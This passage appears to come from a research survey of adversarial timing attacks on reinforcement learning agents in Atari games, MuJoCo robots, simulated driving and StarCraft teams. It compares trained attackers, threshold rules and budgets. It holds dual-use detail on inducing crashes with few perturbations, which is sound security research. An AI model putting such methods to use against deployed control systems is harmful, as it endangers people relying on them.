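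The value rule did no better than random timing in Pong, although Kos and Song had found it far more effective than perturbing every tenth frame. They attacked an A3C agent and tried only one threshold, so the advantage they found may not extend to other victims.

An unattacked game of Pong lasted about 2,500 steps in these experiments. At that length, an attack rate of 3.9% means about 97 perturbations, or four to five for each of the 21 points. Sun and colleagues' planner needed two, but it chose its target actions and used a stronger method to craft perturbations. An untargeted FGSM perturbation may leave the action unchanged or replace it with another action that has the same effect.

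This also makes the trained attacker's success harder to explain. Yu and colleagues scored each step it chose with the two threshold rules. The scores were spread across the whole range instead of clustering at the top, so the attacker had not simply rediscovered a threshold rule. It may have learned which moments matter most, but it may also have learned which screens FGSM works on. The strategically timed attack picks screens on which the victim is confident, and those are probably the hardest for FGSM. Reporting how often each method's perturbations changed the victim's action would help separate the two explanations.

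#### The cost of training

The first experiments used only 10 million frames per attacker. The trained attackers already did best in Pong and, at higher attack rates, in Riverraid. The threshold rules did better in Riverraid at attack rates below 20%, and the results in the other games were close.

Further training reduced both the number of attacks and the victim's return. In Space Invaders with λ at 1, the share of steps perturbed fell from 26% to 10.3%, and the victim's return fell from 714 to 104. In Riverraid with λ at 10, the share fell from 27.8% to 17.9% and the return from 888 to 446.

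At the normal speed of 60 frames per second, 200 million frames take about 39 days to play. A simulator is much faster, so collecting this many is a modest burden for a developer testing an agent or an attacker with a copy of the victim. It is a serious obstacle for someone who can only watch a deployed system.

#### When the victim's network is hidden

Yu and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which they crafted the FGSM perturbations against a second agent with the same architecture as the victim but a different random seed. The attackers trained for 10 million frames. The method still worked well in Pong, where the attacker with λ at 0.1 perturbed 3.1% of steps and the victim's return was −17.2.

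It mostly failed in the other games. In Riverraid, an attacker that perturbed 60% of steps left the victim with 11,176 points, compared with 11,057 when there were practically no attacks. If perturbing that many steps does no damage, the perturbations are probably failing, and better timing could do little to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that perturbations may transfer between agents but that the best moments to attack do not transfer easily. Their results for the trained attacker suggest almost the opposite, because it learned its timing against the real victim and took only its perturbations from the substitute. The conclusion is more plausible for the threshold rules, which took their scores from the substitute.

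"Black-box" here means only that the attacker can't see the victim's weights. The attacker still trains against the victim for 10 million frames and observes every state and reward.

### Why training is hard when few moments matter

An untrained attacker chooses at random, so it perturbs about half of all steps. Each perturbation carries a penalty of λ and most do little damage, so if λ is high the attacker soon learns to wait. It then has few chances to discover that always waiting was a mistake. In the later part of training, Yu and colleagues' attackers chose at random on only 1% of steps, and half of those choices were to wait. An attacker that has settled on waiting therefore perturbs any given step with a probability of 0.5%, and both of two given consecutive steps with a probability of 1 in 40,000. If the damage requires two wrong moves in a row, the attacker may almost never see an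 example of it.

Something like this probably happened in Pong. With λ at 1, the white-box attacker learned never to attack. The black-box attacker had the same penalty and weaker perturbations, but it attacked on about 0.1% of steps, or two or three times per game, and lowered the victim's return from 18.4 to 14.7. That reduction of 3.7 appears to exceed the total penalty for those attacks. If so, the white-box attacker could also have done better by attacking occasionally, but it stopped exploring too soon to learn this.

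Low penalties led to a different failure. In the short Riverraid runs, lowering λ from 1 to 0.001 raised the attack rate from 35% to 92%, but the victim's return also rose, from 407 to 616. A lower penalty can't hurt an attacker that makes the best choices, because it can always keep its old schedule. The difference in return is within the noise of ten episodes, but the attacker gained nothing from more than doubling its perturbations. Some of them may even have helped the victim, since untargeted FGSM pushes the victim away from its preferred action without checking whether the new action is worse.

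This would also explain a surprising result from Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They attacked victims with continuous actions, using a fixed program to craft the perturbations and training only the strategy for when to apply them. The trained strategy did more damage than using the same kind of attack at every step. Skipping steps can be an advantage only if some perturbations help the victim or spoil a better opportunity later.

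A hard budget also makes training harder because the attacker can use it up early in the episode. Suppose an attacker has five perturbations for an episode of 400 steps and at first attacks each step with a probability of one half. It will usually run out after about ten steps, so it learns almost nothing about the other 390. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, found that strict limits made training unstable for an attacker that also chooses the target action. To address this, they had new attackers begin by imitating recordings of earlier successful attacks, and reduced this guidance as the attackers improved.

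### Rewarding successful perturbations as well as damage

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar attacker with a different reward. It too is a DQN with two actions, "none" and "attack", and it leaves the perturbation to a method such as FGSM or PGD. Its reward is the weighted average of a short-term part and a long-term part:

reward = α × (success rate − attack rate) + (1 − α) × fall in the victim's score.

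The success rate is the share of perturbations that succeed. α is 0.5, so both parts count equally. The short-term part gives the attacker frequent feedback, which should make learning easier than if it had to wait for the victim to lose points.

Li and colleagues also use this formula to compare attacks. In one Pong result, the attacker perturbed 4% of steps and the two parts were 0.94 and 0.77, so the overall score was (0.94 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.855, which rounds to 0.86. The attack rate had little influence here, lowering the short-term part by 0.04 and the overall score by 0.02.

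Combining the two parts can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose one attacker makes a single perturbation, which changes the victim's action but not the outcome of the game. Its success rate is 100% and its attack rate is close to zero, so it scores about 0.5 without doing any damage. Another attacker perturbs every step, always succeeds and reduces the victim's score as far as possible. Its success rate and attack rate cancel out, so it also scores 0.5.

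#### The comparison with other timing methods

Li and colleagues' attacker scored 0.98 on Pong with PGD, compared with 0.87 for the strategically timed attack and 0.81 for perturbing at regular intervals. With FGSM on the same game, the strategically timed attack scored 0.86, slightly above their attacker's 0.85.

If neither part of the metric can exceed 1, a score of 0.98 is impressive, because the attacker must do nearly all the possible damage while perturbing no more than about 5% of steps. The 0.87 is harder to interpret, because the threshold rule might have done just as much damage by perturbing a quarter of the steps, or it might have done less damage with few perturbations. Comparing returns at equal attack rates, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

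The comparison also favours the trained attacker because the metric is its own training reward. The threshold rule is untrained and is not designed for a high success rate or a low attack rate, so the trained attacker was expected to have some advantage. The near-tie with FGSM is therefore more informative than the lead with PGD, because it shows a case where training a network on the exact quantity being measured brought no improvement over a simple rule.

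*PGN* (2023), which presents a network for generating perturbations quickly, criticises this approach for needing a lot of training beforehand and for still relying on slow methods such as PGD. The second objection is weaker for an attacker that perturbs only a few steps, because it runs PGD only on those steps and decides whether to attack with one pass through a small network. However, PGD still has to finish before the victim acts.

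#### Using the attacker somewhere else

Li and colleagues tested whether a trained timing policy still works under new conditions. A policy trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 on Pong. The two games look nothing alike, and a network trained to recognise critical moments in a submarine game would not be expected to recognise a ball approaching a paddle as one. The metric doesn't show whether the attacker made a few perturbations that nearly all failed or perturbed almost every step and still did little damage, since either would produce a score this low.

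Changing the crafting method after training lowered the policy's score less. This suggests that the policy had learned something about the game, and not only which screens its original method worked on. The result also makes it somewhat less likely that Yu and colleagues' attacker had learned only which screens its method worked on, although they didn't run the same test.

In another test, Li and colleagues retrained the victims on perturbed observations, a defence called adversarial training, and reported that their attack remained effective. This test doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the perturbations. A retrained victim may still have the same critical moments, since those depend largely on the game, but the attack also needs perturbations that still fool it. Running the threshold rule against the retrained victims would show whether learned timing made the attack harder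 to defend against.

### Learning how long to attack

Most trained attackers from 2025 and 2026 choose the target action or the perturbation as well as when to attack. The jammer that Haroon and colleagues built in 2026 is an exception. It blocks a controller's commands and has no perturbation to craft, so it learns only when to block them.

At each decision, the jammer chooses how long to block the channel, from zero to eight ticks. This makes long attacks easier to discover. An attacker that picks one of the nine lengths at random has a one in nine chance of blocking eight ticks in a row, compared with one in 256 for an attacker that decides separately at each tick with even odds.

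The jammer earns a point whenever the system moves further from its balance point and loses one whenever it doesn't. It also receives a reward that grows with the distance from balance, a penalty for jamming and a bonus for a crash. Haroon and colleagues set the bonus at 100. The controllers' own training used a penalty of 1,000 for a crash, but a bonus that large would have been so much bigger than the penalty for jamming that the attacker's network would have struggled to learn the difference between jamming and waiting.

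They compared the jammer with the one-tick forecasting rule described earlier and with a rule that jams in regular bursts without observing anything. In one test, the controller balanced a pole on a cart and decided when to send its next command. The forecasting rule needed 0.91 seconds of jamming to cause a crash, the regular bursts 0.61 and the trained jammer 0.40. In one recorded episode, the trained jammer waited about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then blocked every command until it fell.

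On a simulated drone, however, the regular bursts beat the trained jammer against two of the four controllers. They needed 0.60 and 0.64 seconds, while the jammer needed 1.07 and 1.24, with large differences between training runs. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the one-point reward for moving away from balance. Near the balance point, the attacker earns this reward for any slight drift, so it jams when jamming achieves little. The short-term part of Li and colleagues' reward carries a similar risk, because it rewards successful perturbations that do no harm. Yu and colleagues' reward avoids this risk because it has no such term, but their attacker learns only the penalty for attacking until the victim loses reward.

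Haroon and colleagues also trained jammers that received noisy measurements of the drone. These jammers still caused a crash in every episode, and on average they needed slightly less jamming than jammers with exact measurements (0.47 to 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.65). Noise is unlikely to make an attacker better informed, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs, since each figure is an average over only three. Differences of a few tenths of a second between the trained jammer and the simple rules are therefore weak evidence on this system, especially where results varied widely between training runs.

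## Can one attacker learn both the moment and the wrong action?

The trained attackers in the previous section choose only when to perturb, and they waste some perturbations because a fixed program chooses which wrong action to induce. Even a rule that always targets the victim's lowest-rated action picks each target without considering the next. In Pong, two such perturbations could push the paddle up and then back down, cancelling each other. An attacker that learns both the timing and the target action can choose wrong actions that build on each other, but it has more to learn.

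### The Antagonist Attack

Sun and colleagues designed the Antagonist Attack to avoid the hand-written divergence function that their Critical Point Attack needs. At each time step, a network called the antagonist receives the true state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5 and the attacker has made fewer than N perturbations, the attacker uses the C&W method to craft a perturbation to make the victim take the target action. Otherwise the victim receives the true state. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the attacker doesn't have to know what counts as failure in each new task.

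A separate antagonist was trained for each N from 1 to 5, and test results were averaged over 20 random seeds. In the robot tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each antagonist trained for 8 million frames.

| Task | Perturbed steps needed to break the victim |
|---|---|
| Pong | 3 per life |
| Breakout | 3 per life |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | 2 |
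| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 5 |

(The paper's abstract gives "fewer than 5" for the four robot tasks, but HalfCheetah needs exactly five.)

The differences between the robots probably come more from the rules of the tasks than from the victims. In the standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, the episode ends when the robot falls or the pole tips too far, so the victim can lose all its later reward in a single bad moment. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so the victim loses little from a stumble if it recovers, and the attacker has to do lasting damage.

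In Pong, the antagonist needed three perturbations, compared with two for the Critical Point Attack and six for the strategically timed attack. An antagonist with N set to 2 could choose the same two steps and target actions as the Critical Point Attack, so the third perturbation is a sign of incomplete training. Sun and colleagues explain that the antagonist has to explore without any knowledge of the task.

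### A budget that the antagonist cannot see

The antagonist's only input is the victim's state. A counter outside the network enforces the limit of N perturbations, so the number remaining is not part of the antagonist's input, although the best decision depends on it.

In the five-step episode from earlier, an attacker that reaches step 2 should attack if it has two perturbations left and wait if it has only one. The antagonist receives the same input in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

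A fully trained antagonist can sometimes avoid this problem. If the episode unfolds the same way every time and the antagonist always makes the same choice in a given state, the current state is enough to work out how many perturbations it has used. But this fails during training, when the antagonist tries random choices, and in games like Pong, where nearly the same screen can appear in many rallies.

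The counter causes a second problem. After the attacker has used its N perturbations, the antagonist keeps making decisions, and the training algorithm stores them with the rewards that follow, as if they had affected the game. In a standard 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode, an antagonist that uses all five of its perturbations in the first five steps makes 995 more decisions that have no effect, and attacking and waiting appear equally good in those records.

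### Separating the two decisions

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy*, split the attacker into two policies, one that decides whether to attack and one that chooses the target action. They also clip and pad the recorded episodes before training to reduce the effect of perturbed steps being so rare.

Separating the two decisions helps because the target action matters only when the attacker attacks. An attacker that makes three perturbations in 30 steps also outputs 27 target actions that have no effect. The random rewards that follow these unused targets cancel out on average but add noise to training.

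With PPO, a common training algorithm, a target action that the attacker picks but doesn't use can also interfere with learning when to attack. PPO divides the new probability of a decision by its old probability, and stops reinforcing a good decision once this ratio exceeds a limit, usually 1.2. If the attacker treats timing and target as one decision, the ratio is the product of the timing ratio and the target ratio. Suppose the attacker rightly waited at some step, and training has since made that step's unused target 25% more likely. The combined ratio is then 1.25, so PPO stops reinforcing the decision to wait even though the probability of waiting hasn't changed.

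*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker for simulated driving that chooses both when to attack and which wrong action to target. The training algorithm ignores the target action's gradient at every step where the attacker waited.

Mo and colleagues also prepare a store of universal perturbations that each work on many observations, so the attacker can look one up instead of computing it while the victim waits to act. Fan and colleagues, describing this method in *Less is More*, say that these perturbations always make the victim choose the target action. That would make learning easier, because the attacker would in effect control the victim on the steps it selects. If perturbations sometimes fail, the attacker can mistake a well-chosen moment for a bad one.

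Storing precomputed perturbations suits a game like Pong, which has six possible target actions. Fan and colleagues attack a car whose acceleration can take any value in a range. They considered it too difficult to design universal perturbations for so many actions and traffic situations, so they went back to crafting each perturbation as needed.

### Rewarding only collisions

The victim in *Less is More* drives a simulated car that has to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. Its 26 inputs describe its own speed and direction and the positions and movements of the six nearest cars, and its output is an acceleration between −1 and 1. Its reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, 15 metres per second, with 1 subtracted if it crashes.

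The attacker outputs a target acceleration and a switch value, and it attacks when the switch value is zero or above. FGSM or PGD then computes the perturbation. The attacker observes the victim's state, the number of perturbations left and the victim's intended acceleration. The intended acceleration adds no information to the state, because the victim's policy is fixed, but including it saves the attacker from having to learn that policy. The number of perturbations left can't be inferred from the state.

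The attacker receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues rejected the negative of the victim's reward, which Mo and colleagues had used, because it might teach the attacker to slow the car down instead of crashing it. In their results, an unattacked victim trained with PPO collected about 26 points per episode, and one that the attacker usually crashed collected about 16, so a crash removes roughly 10 points. An attacker that perturbed every step and kept the car stationary could remove nearly all 26, so it would earn more under the negated reward than by causing a crash.

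Return is a poor guide to danger here, as a comparison with one of the baselines confirms. This baseline picks a random target acceleration at every step. With FGSM, it reduced the PPO victim's return to 16.9 and caused crashes in 46% of episodes. The trained attacker reduced the return to 15.7 and caused crashes in 96%. The two attackers would have scored almost equally on the negated reward.

The objection is weaker when the attacker has only a few perturbations. The car can accelerate as hard as it can brake, so the victim loses at most about three points from three steps of forced braking if it speeds up again at once. It loses much more in a crash, so an attacker that had learned the negated reward perfectly would still aim for collisions. But forced braking gives the attacker a small gain from the first training episode, while causing a collision requires several correct choices. The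 attacker might therefore settle on braking before it discovers that a crash earns much more.

#### What cutting off an episode hides

Fan and colleagues end each training episode as soon as the attacker has used its last perturbation, a method they call *trajectory clipping*. This solves the antagonist's second problem, because every recorded decision comes from a time when the attacker still had perturbations left.

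However, clipping also removes whatever happens after the last perturbation. Suppose the attacker may perturb three steps, and its third perturbation makes the car accelerate into the junction, where it hits another car two steps later. The training episode has ended by then, so the attacker receives a reward of 0 for a successful attack. Sun and colleagues found that a wrong steering angle in TORCS usually took a few steps to show its effect. An attacker with one perturbation and clipped episodes would never learn an attack with such a delay.

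Clipping also gives the attacker a reason not to use all the perturbations it is allowed, since the last one is rewarded only if the collision is immediate. This may partly explain why raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the average number of perturbations only from 2.58 to 3.00. Another possible explanation is that three well-timed perturbations are usually enough to cause a crash. The attacker caused crashes in 86% of episodes with the lower limit and 94% with the higher one.

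A simple remedy for both problems could be to run the simulated episode to its end without recording any more decisions, and credit the outcome to the last recorded decision. This would keep useless decisions out of the training data and still reward delayed collisions.

Fan and colleagues list ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, among their contributions, but their experiments include none. The paper therefore doesn't show how much the remaining count, the collision reward or the clipping contributed.

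### The left-turn experiment

The victims were four driving agents, trained with PPO, SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL. The first three are general-purpose algorithms, while FNI-RL is designed for safe driving. The victims and the attackers each trained for only 12,000 steps, or about 400 full episodes. Each result below comes from 100 test episodes of at most 30 steps, with perturbations generated by FGSM.

| Victim | Crashes without an attack | Crashes, attack at every step | Average perturbations | Crashes, trained timing | Average perturbations |
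|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% | 17.42 | 96% | 2.51 |
| SAC | 0% | 94% | 20.12 | 88% | 2.70 |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% | 17.42 | 94% | 2.04 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% | 16.72 | 94% | 2.78 |

The attacker that chose its moments did about as well against PPO as the unlimited attacker, with about a seventh as many perturbations. The difference between 96% and 98% could easily be chance over 100 episodes. The unlimited attacker made 17 perturbations rather than 30 because most of its episodes ended early in a crash.

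The PPO and TD3 victims drove poorly even without an attack, so some of their collisions under attack would have happened anyway. The SAC and FNI-RL results are better evidence that the attack works, because those victims rarely crashed on their own and the trained attacker still caused collisions in about nine episodes out of ten.

With PGD perturbations against SAC, the sparse attacker caused crashes in 98% of episodes, compared with 79% for the unlimited attacker. In principle, an attacker that acts at every step can do at least as well as a sparse one, because it can always target the acceleration that the victim would choose anyway. The gap is therefore evidence that the unlimited attacker was poorly trained, and it may be a weaker baseline than it looks in other comparisons too.

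Fan and colleagues also tested an attacker that replaces the victim's acceleration directly. Against PPO, it caused a crash in every episode with an average of 1.59 interventions. This suggests that the observation attack uses one perturbation to make up for its imperfect control of the victim. But against SAC, the direct attacker used 3.90 interventions, more than the observation attacker's 2.70, so differences of this size may also come from training.

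Fan and colleagues report in their summary that the attack causes crashes in more than 90% of episodes "within three attacks in most cases". Three is an average, and some episodes used many more. When they limited the number of perturbations during testing, three or four were enough for a collision rate above 70% in most cases. They explain that perturbations sometimes fail and the attacker needs more to correct the result.

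The trained attackers caused crashes in 88% to 98% of episodes in heavy traffic and 64% to 84% in light traffic, where a car pushed into a junction at the wrong moment has fewer cars to hit.

#### How the efficiency score works

To compare attacks that differ in both damage and number of perturbations, Fan and colleagues defined attack efficiency as

AE = CR · e^(−k · ANA),

where CR is the collision rate, ANA is the average number of attacks per episode and k is a constant that they set to 0.05. At this value, each extra perturbation lowers the score by about 5%. Against PPO, the trained attacker scores 0.96 × e^(−0.1255) = 0.85, and attacking every step scores 0.98 × e^(−0.871) = 0.41. The improvement is about 106%.

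This percentage depends almost entirely on k:

| k | Attack at every step | Trained timing | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −2% |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 106% |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 335% |

The trained attacker ranks ahead for any k above about 0.0014, so the ranking is robust, but the size of the lead depends on which k is chosen. A value for k would be meaningful if it reflected a real drawback of perturbing, such as the chance that each perturbation triggers an alarm. Fan and colleagues describe k only as a way to adjust the weight of the two quantities.

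The score also counts collisions that the attacker didn't cause. In light traffic, the PPO victim crashed in 32% of episodes without any attack, so an attacker that did nothing would score 0.32. Under the FGSM attack at every step, the victim crashed in 70% of episodes, yet that attack scored 0.25 in the paper.

Fan and colleagues report that in normal traffic, their attack improves the efficiency score by an average of 160.47% over attacking every step. The scores in their table, which cover four victims and two crafting methods for each, give an average improvement of about 120%. They present 130% as the minimum for all cases, but only one of the eight comparisons exceeds it. The collision rates and perturbation counts are better evidence for the attack than the efficiency score.

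### Learning what to induce at every step

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) covers how to choose the wrong action but not when to attack. Its attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), perturbs the agent at every time step. The paper's "budget", ε, limits the size of each perturbation, so it doesn't restrict the number of steps attacked.

PA-AD divides the work between a trained *director* and an *actor*, which is a fixed optimisation procedure. If the victim always takes its most probable action, the director outputs a target action. The actor then searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the target's probability as far as possible above those of the other actions. If the victim samples its actions, the director instead outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities. For example, if the actions are up, down and stay, the direction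 (−1, 1, 0) shifts probability from up to down. The numbers must sum to zero because any probability one action gains must come from the others.

The actor pushes the probabilities as far in the chosen direction as ε allows. Sun, Zheng and colleagues proved that the attacker loses nothing by always doing this. Intuitively, if shifting the probabilities one way lowers the victim's expected return, shifting them further the same way lowers it more. They also proved that the best director produces the strongest possible attack for a given ε, provided the actor solves its part exactly.

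The director's main practical advantage is that it has little to output. It chooses among at most 18 actions, whereas an earlier method, SA-RL, trains the attacker to produce the whole perturbation, which is 28,224 numbers for a stack of four Atari frames. The experiments compared PA-AD and SA-RL after the same number of training steps and averaged each Atari result over 1,000 episodes. In Pong against a DQN, with ε at 0.0002 (about a twentieth of one grey level), PA-AD lowered the victim's return from 21 to −21, while SA-RL lowered it only to 20.

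PA-AD's advantage was smaller on simulated robots, whose observations contain far fewer numbers. On Hopper, which has 11 numbers per observation, PA-AD reduced the return from 3,167 to 160, while SA-RL reduced it to 636. On HalfCheetah, which has 17, SA-RL lowered it further than PA-AD did, to −660 compared with −356. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs white-box access.

These are among the most damaging attacks on observations, but they don't show that an attacker needs to act at every step. Against a victim that takes its most probable action, the director works almost like the antagonist without the timing output. Adding "wait" to the director's choices and the number of perturbations left to its input would turn PA-AD into an attack that perturbs a limited number of steps. The argument for pushing as far as possible would still hold at each step the attacker chose to perturb.

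In 2026, He and colleagues criticised attacks guided by future reward because their perturbations are too loosely connected across time steps. Their own Transformer is meant to strengthen that connection. This could help a sparse attacker whose wrong moves have to follow one another, but it would help less if there were long gaps between perturbations.

### Later attacks on driving agents

In *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), Fan and colleagues changed the reward so that the attacker earns a point only for a collision that its attack causes. The attacker no longer gets credit for crashes that a poor driver would have had anyway. They also added a second task, in which the car joins a main road from a slip road, and trained each attacker for 512,000 steps instead of 12,000.

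Their main addition is the guidance from earlier attackers mentioned in the previous section. They discard some of the recorded steps where the attacker waited, because these greatly outnumber the attacks. A set of networks, called the expert, learns to copy the remaining decisions. Training then penalizes a new attacker for departing from the expert. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

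Fan and colleagues proved that the attacker can't reach the best policy if β is constant and the expert is imperfect. They therefore make β proportional to a power of the gap between the attacker's average return and the highest possible return. If that power is 2, β is 25 times as large for an attacker that succeeds in half its episodes as for one that succeeds in 90%.

The expert's own results show that the left turn is a fairly easy target. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of four perturbations, the expert caused crashes in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. Raising the limit to seven increased these rates to 67% and 53%. In merges, the expert came close to the limit, averaging 3.93 perturbations out of four and 6.14 out of seven. The average of about three perturbations in *Less is More* may therefore not apply to other driving tasks.

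In the left turn and the merge, with ε at 0.05 and a limit of four, guided attackers with a shrinking β improved on unguided ones by more than 10% in both collision rate and efficiency. Two simpler ways of using the expert improved the collision rate by about 7%. These results are averages over five training runs per method, so they are more reliable than results from a single run. The new attackers still train on clipped episodes, so they too may miss attacks whose damage comes after the last perturbation.

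#### Training a driver against the attacker

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) pairs an attacker that searches for critical weaknesses with a driver trained to withstand it. Wei and colleagues argue that existing defences of this type mostly prepare drivers for continuous attacks, and they trained a driver against sparse ones.

Their attacker has the same inputs as the one in *Less is More* and a hard limit on its perturbations. It earns reward only for safety failures such as collisions, while the driver earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions. Their goals are therefore not exactly opposite, because the attacker gets no reward for slowing the driver down.

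A sparse attacker gives the driver few attacks to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore store attacked and unattacked experience separately and draw on both during training, so that the rare attacks are not underrepresented. They also limit how much the driver's action probabilities may change between the true observation and the perturbed one. This limit applies only to attacked steps, because the two observations are identical at other steps.

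In normal traffic, the resulting driving agent crashed in 3.67% of episodes. Wei and colleagues describe this as 46.1% below the baselines, which implies a baseline rate of about 6.8%. When attacked at every step, the agent matched the success rate of the best earlier methods and crashed 26.83% less often.

These rates, even for the baselines, are far below the roughly 90% in *Less is More*. The experiments are not directly comparable, but if the attacks were similarly strong, most of the protection came from adversarial training in general, and concentrating on critical moments added less. The hardest test for such a driver is a new attacker trained against its final version, because an attacker that learned its timing on an earlier version may strike at moments the driver has since learned to handle.

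## How does the timing problem change when several agents are involved?

An attacker facing a single agent chooses when to perturb it and which wrong action to cause. When it faces a team, it also chooses which agents to perturb, so it must divide one budget across agents as well as time steps. Suppose the attacker may make three perturbations in an episode of 100 steps. With one agent, it can choose the three steps in 161,700 ways. With five agents, there are 5 × 100 = 500 agent-step pairs, and it can choose three of them in 500 × 499 × 498 / 6, or about 20.7 million, ways.

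This count assumes a limit on the number of perturbed observations. Some papers instead limit the number of attacked time steps and let the attacker perturb any number of agents at each one. With five agents, three attacked steps then allow up to 15 perturbations. The number of possible plans rises to about 4.8 billion, because the attacker can choose any of 31 groups of agents at each attacked step.

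The recursion for a single victim still defines the best attack. At each step, the attacker compares waiting with striking each group its attack budget allows. This comparison is easy with 31 groups, but there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the most damaging group is NP-hard. Their attacker picks a group at the start and keeps it for the whole episode, so it makes no timing decision. It builds the group one agent at a time, either greedily or with a trained policy, and this beat other selection methods in 17 of 18 tasks. A greedy search can miss two agents that cause harm only when both fail, just as ranking single steps missed the bend in the road.

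### Dividing a budget between agents

*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) solves a small version of the problem exactly. Several attackers falsify the states that several victims observe. Each attacker has its own budget, and the amount an attack uses depends on which attacker targets which victim. The method extends the single-victim recursion by tracking each attacker's remaining budget, and it finds which attackers should attack which victims and what false state to show them.

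In another version, the budgets refill at every step. The attackers then have no reason to hold resources back, so they only decide how to divide each step's resources among the victims. Using more resources on a victim raises the chance of misleading it. The method solves this allocation separately for each step and uses dynamic programming to account for the states that follow. *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (2024) combines the same two calculations.

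The test had two attackers and two victims, which moved among three locations on a circle for five steps. When the budgets covered the whole episode, the victims collected 51% of their unattacked reward and 61% of what they collected under randomly chosen attacks. When the budgets refilled, they collected 28% and 52%, respectively.

These results are weak evidence about timing. In the whole-episode test, one attacker had a budget of 10 and each strike on a victim used 1, so it could strike both victims at all five steps. The victims also moved independently and collected separate rewards, so one victim's mistake could not hurt the other.

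### Disrupting a team in StarCraft

In *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Zhang (2022) attacked teams of trained agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only the area around that unit. Most of the teams had trained with QMIX, a method that learns action values for each agent and combines them into one value for the whole team.

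The attacker overrides the actions of certain units, which gives it more control than falsifying their observations would. At each step it picks an action for every unit under attack, and picking the action the unit would have chosen anyway amounts to waiting. It incurs a penalty of λ for each action it changes, so changing the actions of two units at one step incurs 2λ. Hu and Zhang trained this attacker with QMIX as well.

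They compared it with random timing and with the threshold rule of Lin and colleagues, measuring each win rate over 1,000 battles. For their own method, they trained five attackers, dropped those with the highest and lowest win rates, and reported the other three. The table shows the average of those three.

| Team | Units attacked | Wins without attack | Wins, trained attacker | Actions changed per battle | Wins, threshold rule | Actions changed per battle |
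|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 1 marine | 97.2% | 0.0% | 4.3 | 26.7% | 15.7 |
| 8 marines | 1 marine | 87.9% | 0.2% | 6.4 | 24.1% | 8.3 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the colossus | 99.5% | 0.0% | 4.1 | 45.7% | 5.8 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 1 stalker, 1 zealot | 99.5% | 48.7% | 30.3 | 68.8% | 51.4 |
| 25 marines | 1 marine | 98.4% | 69.4% | 37.6 | – | – |
| 25 marines | 5 marines | 98.4% | 17.2% | 18.6 | 42.8% | 29.8 |

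The trained attacker did more damage with fewer changes in every comparison the table allows. Another baseline learned when to attack but always forced the lowest-valued action. Against three marines, it did as well as the full attacker, which also learned which action to force. In a battle against a swarm of exploding units called banelings, this baseline changed one unit's actions 7.2 times and the team still won 54% of the time. The full attacker changed 4.7 actions and cut the win rate to 8%, so learning which action to force, as well as when, helps on some maps.

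Hu and Zhang chose beforehand which units to attack and left the joint choice of units and moments to later work. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a network called the Switcher makes both choices at once. At each step it either waits or makes one agent fail, so with a team of five it has six options. Another policy then controls the failing agent. Each failure lowers the Switcher's reward by a fixed amount. In a variant with a hard limit on the number of failures, the Switcher instead receives the number left as part of its state.

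Mguni and colleagues built the Switcher to train teams that can cope with a broken member. On a traffic grid, it concentrated failures at junctions and at entry and exit points. In a pursuit game, teams trained with it outperformed teams trained with randomly timed failures. This is indirect evidence that the Switcher finds important moments, because the experiment measured how well the trained teams performed, not how much the failures harmed a fixed team.

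An attacker that can only perturb observations has a harder task. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one network picks an agent at each step and another picks the wrong action to steer it toward. The attacker cannot see inside the team's networks, so it trains stand-in agents to imitate them and uses their gradients to craft the perturbation. The two networks cannot choose when to attack because they have no option to wait.

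### Striking the agents that come to help

The Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues, whose planner appeared earlier, exploits the way a StarCraft team responds when one member gets into trouble. Each four-step strike works like this:

1. The attacker picks one agent at random and forces the action that most reduces the team's action value.
2. It estimates how the other agents would respond. To do this, it adjusts their action values by one gradient step, as if they were learning to make up for the loss.
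3. It converts each agent's values before and after the adjustment into probabilities with the softmax function, and selects the agents whose probabilities change most.
4. For the next three steps, it forces harmful actions on the selected agents.

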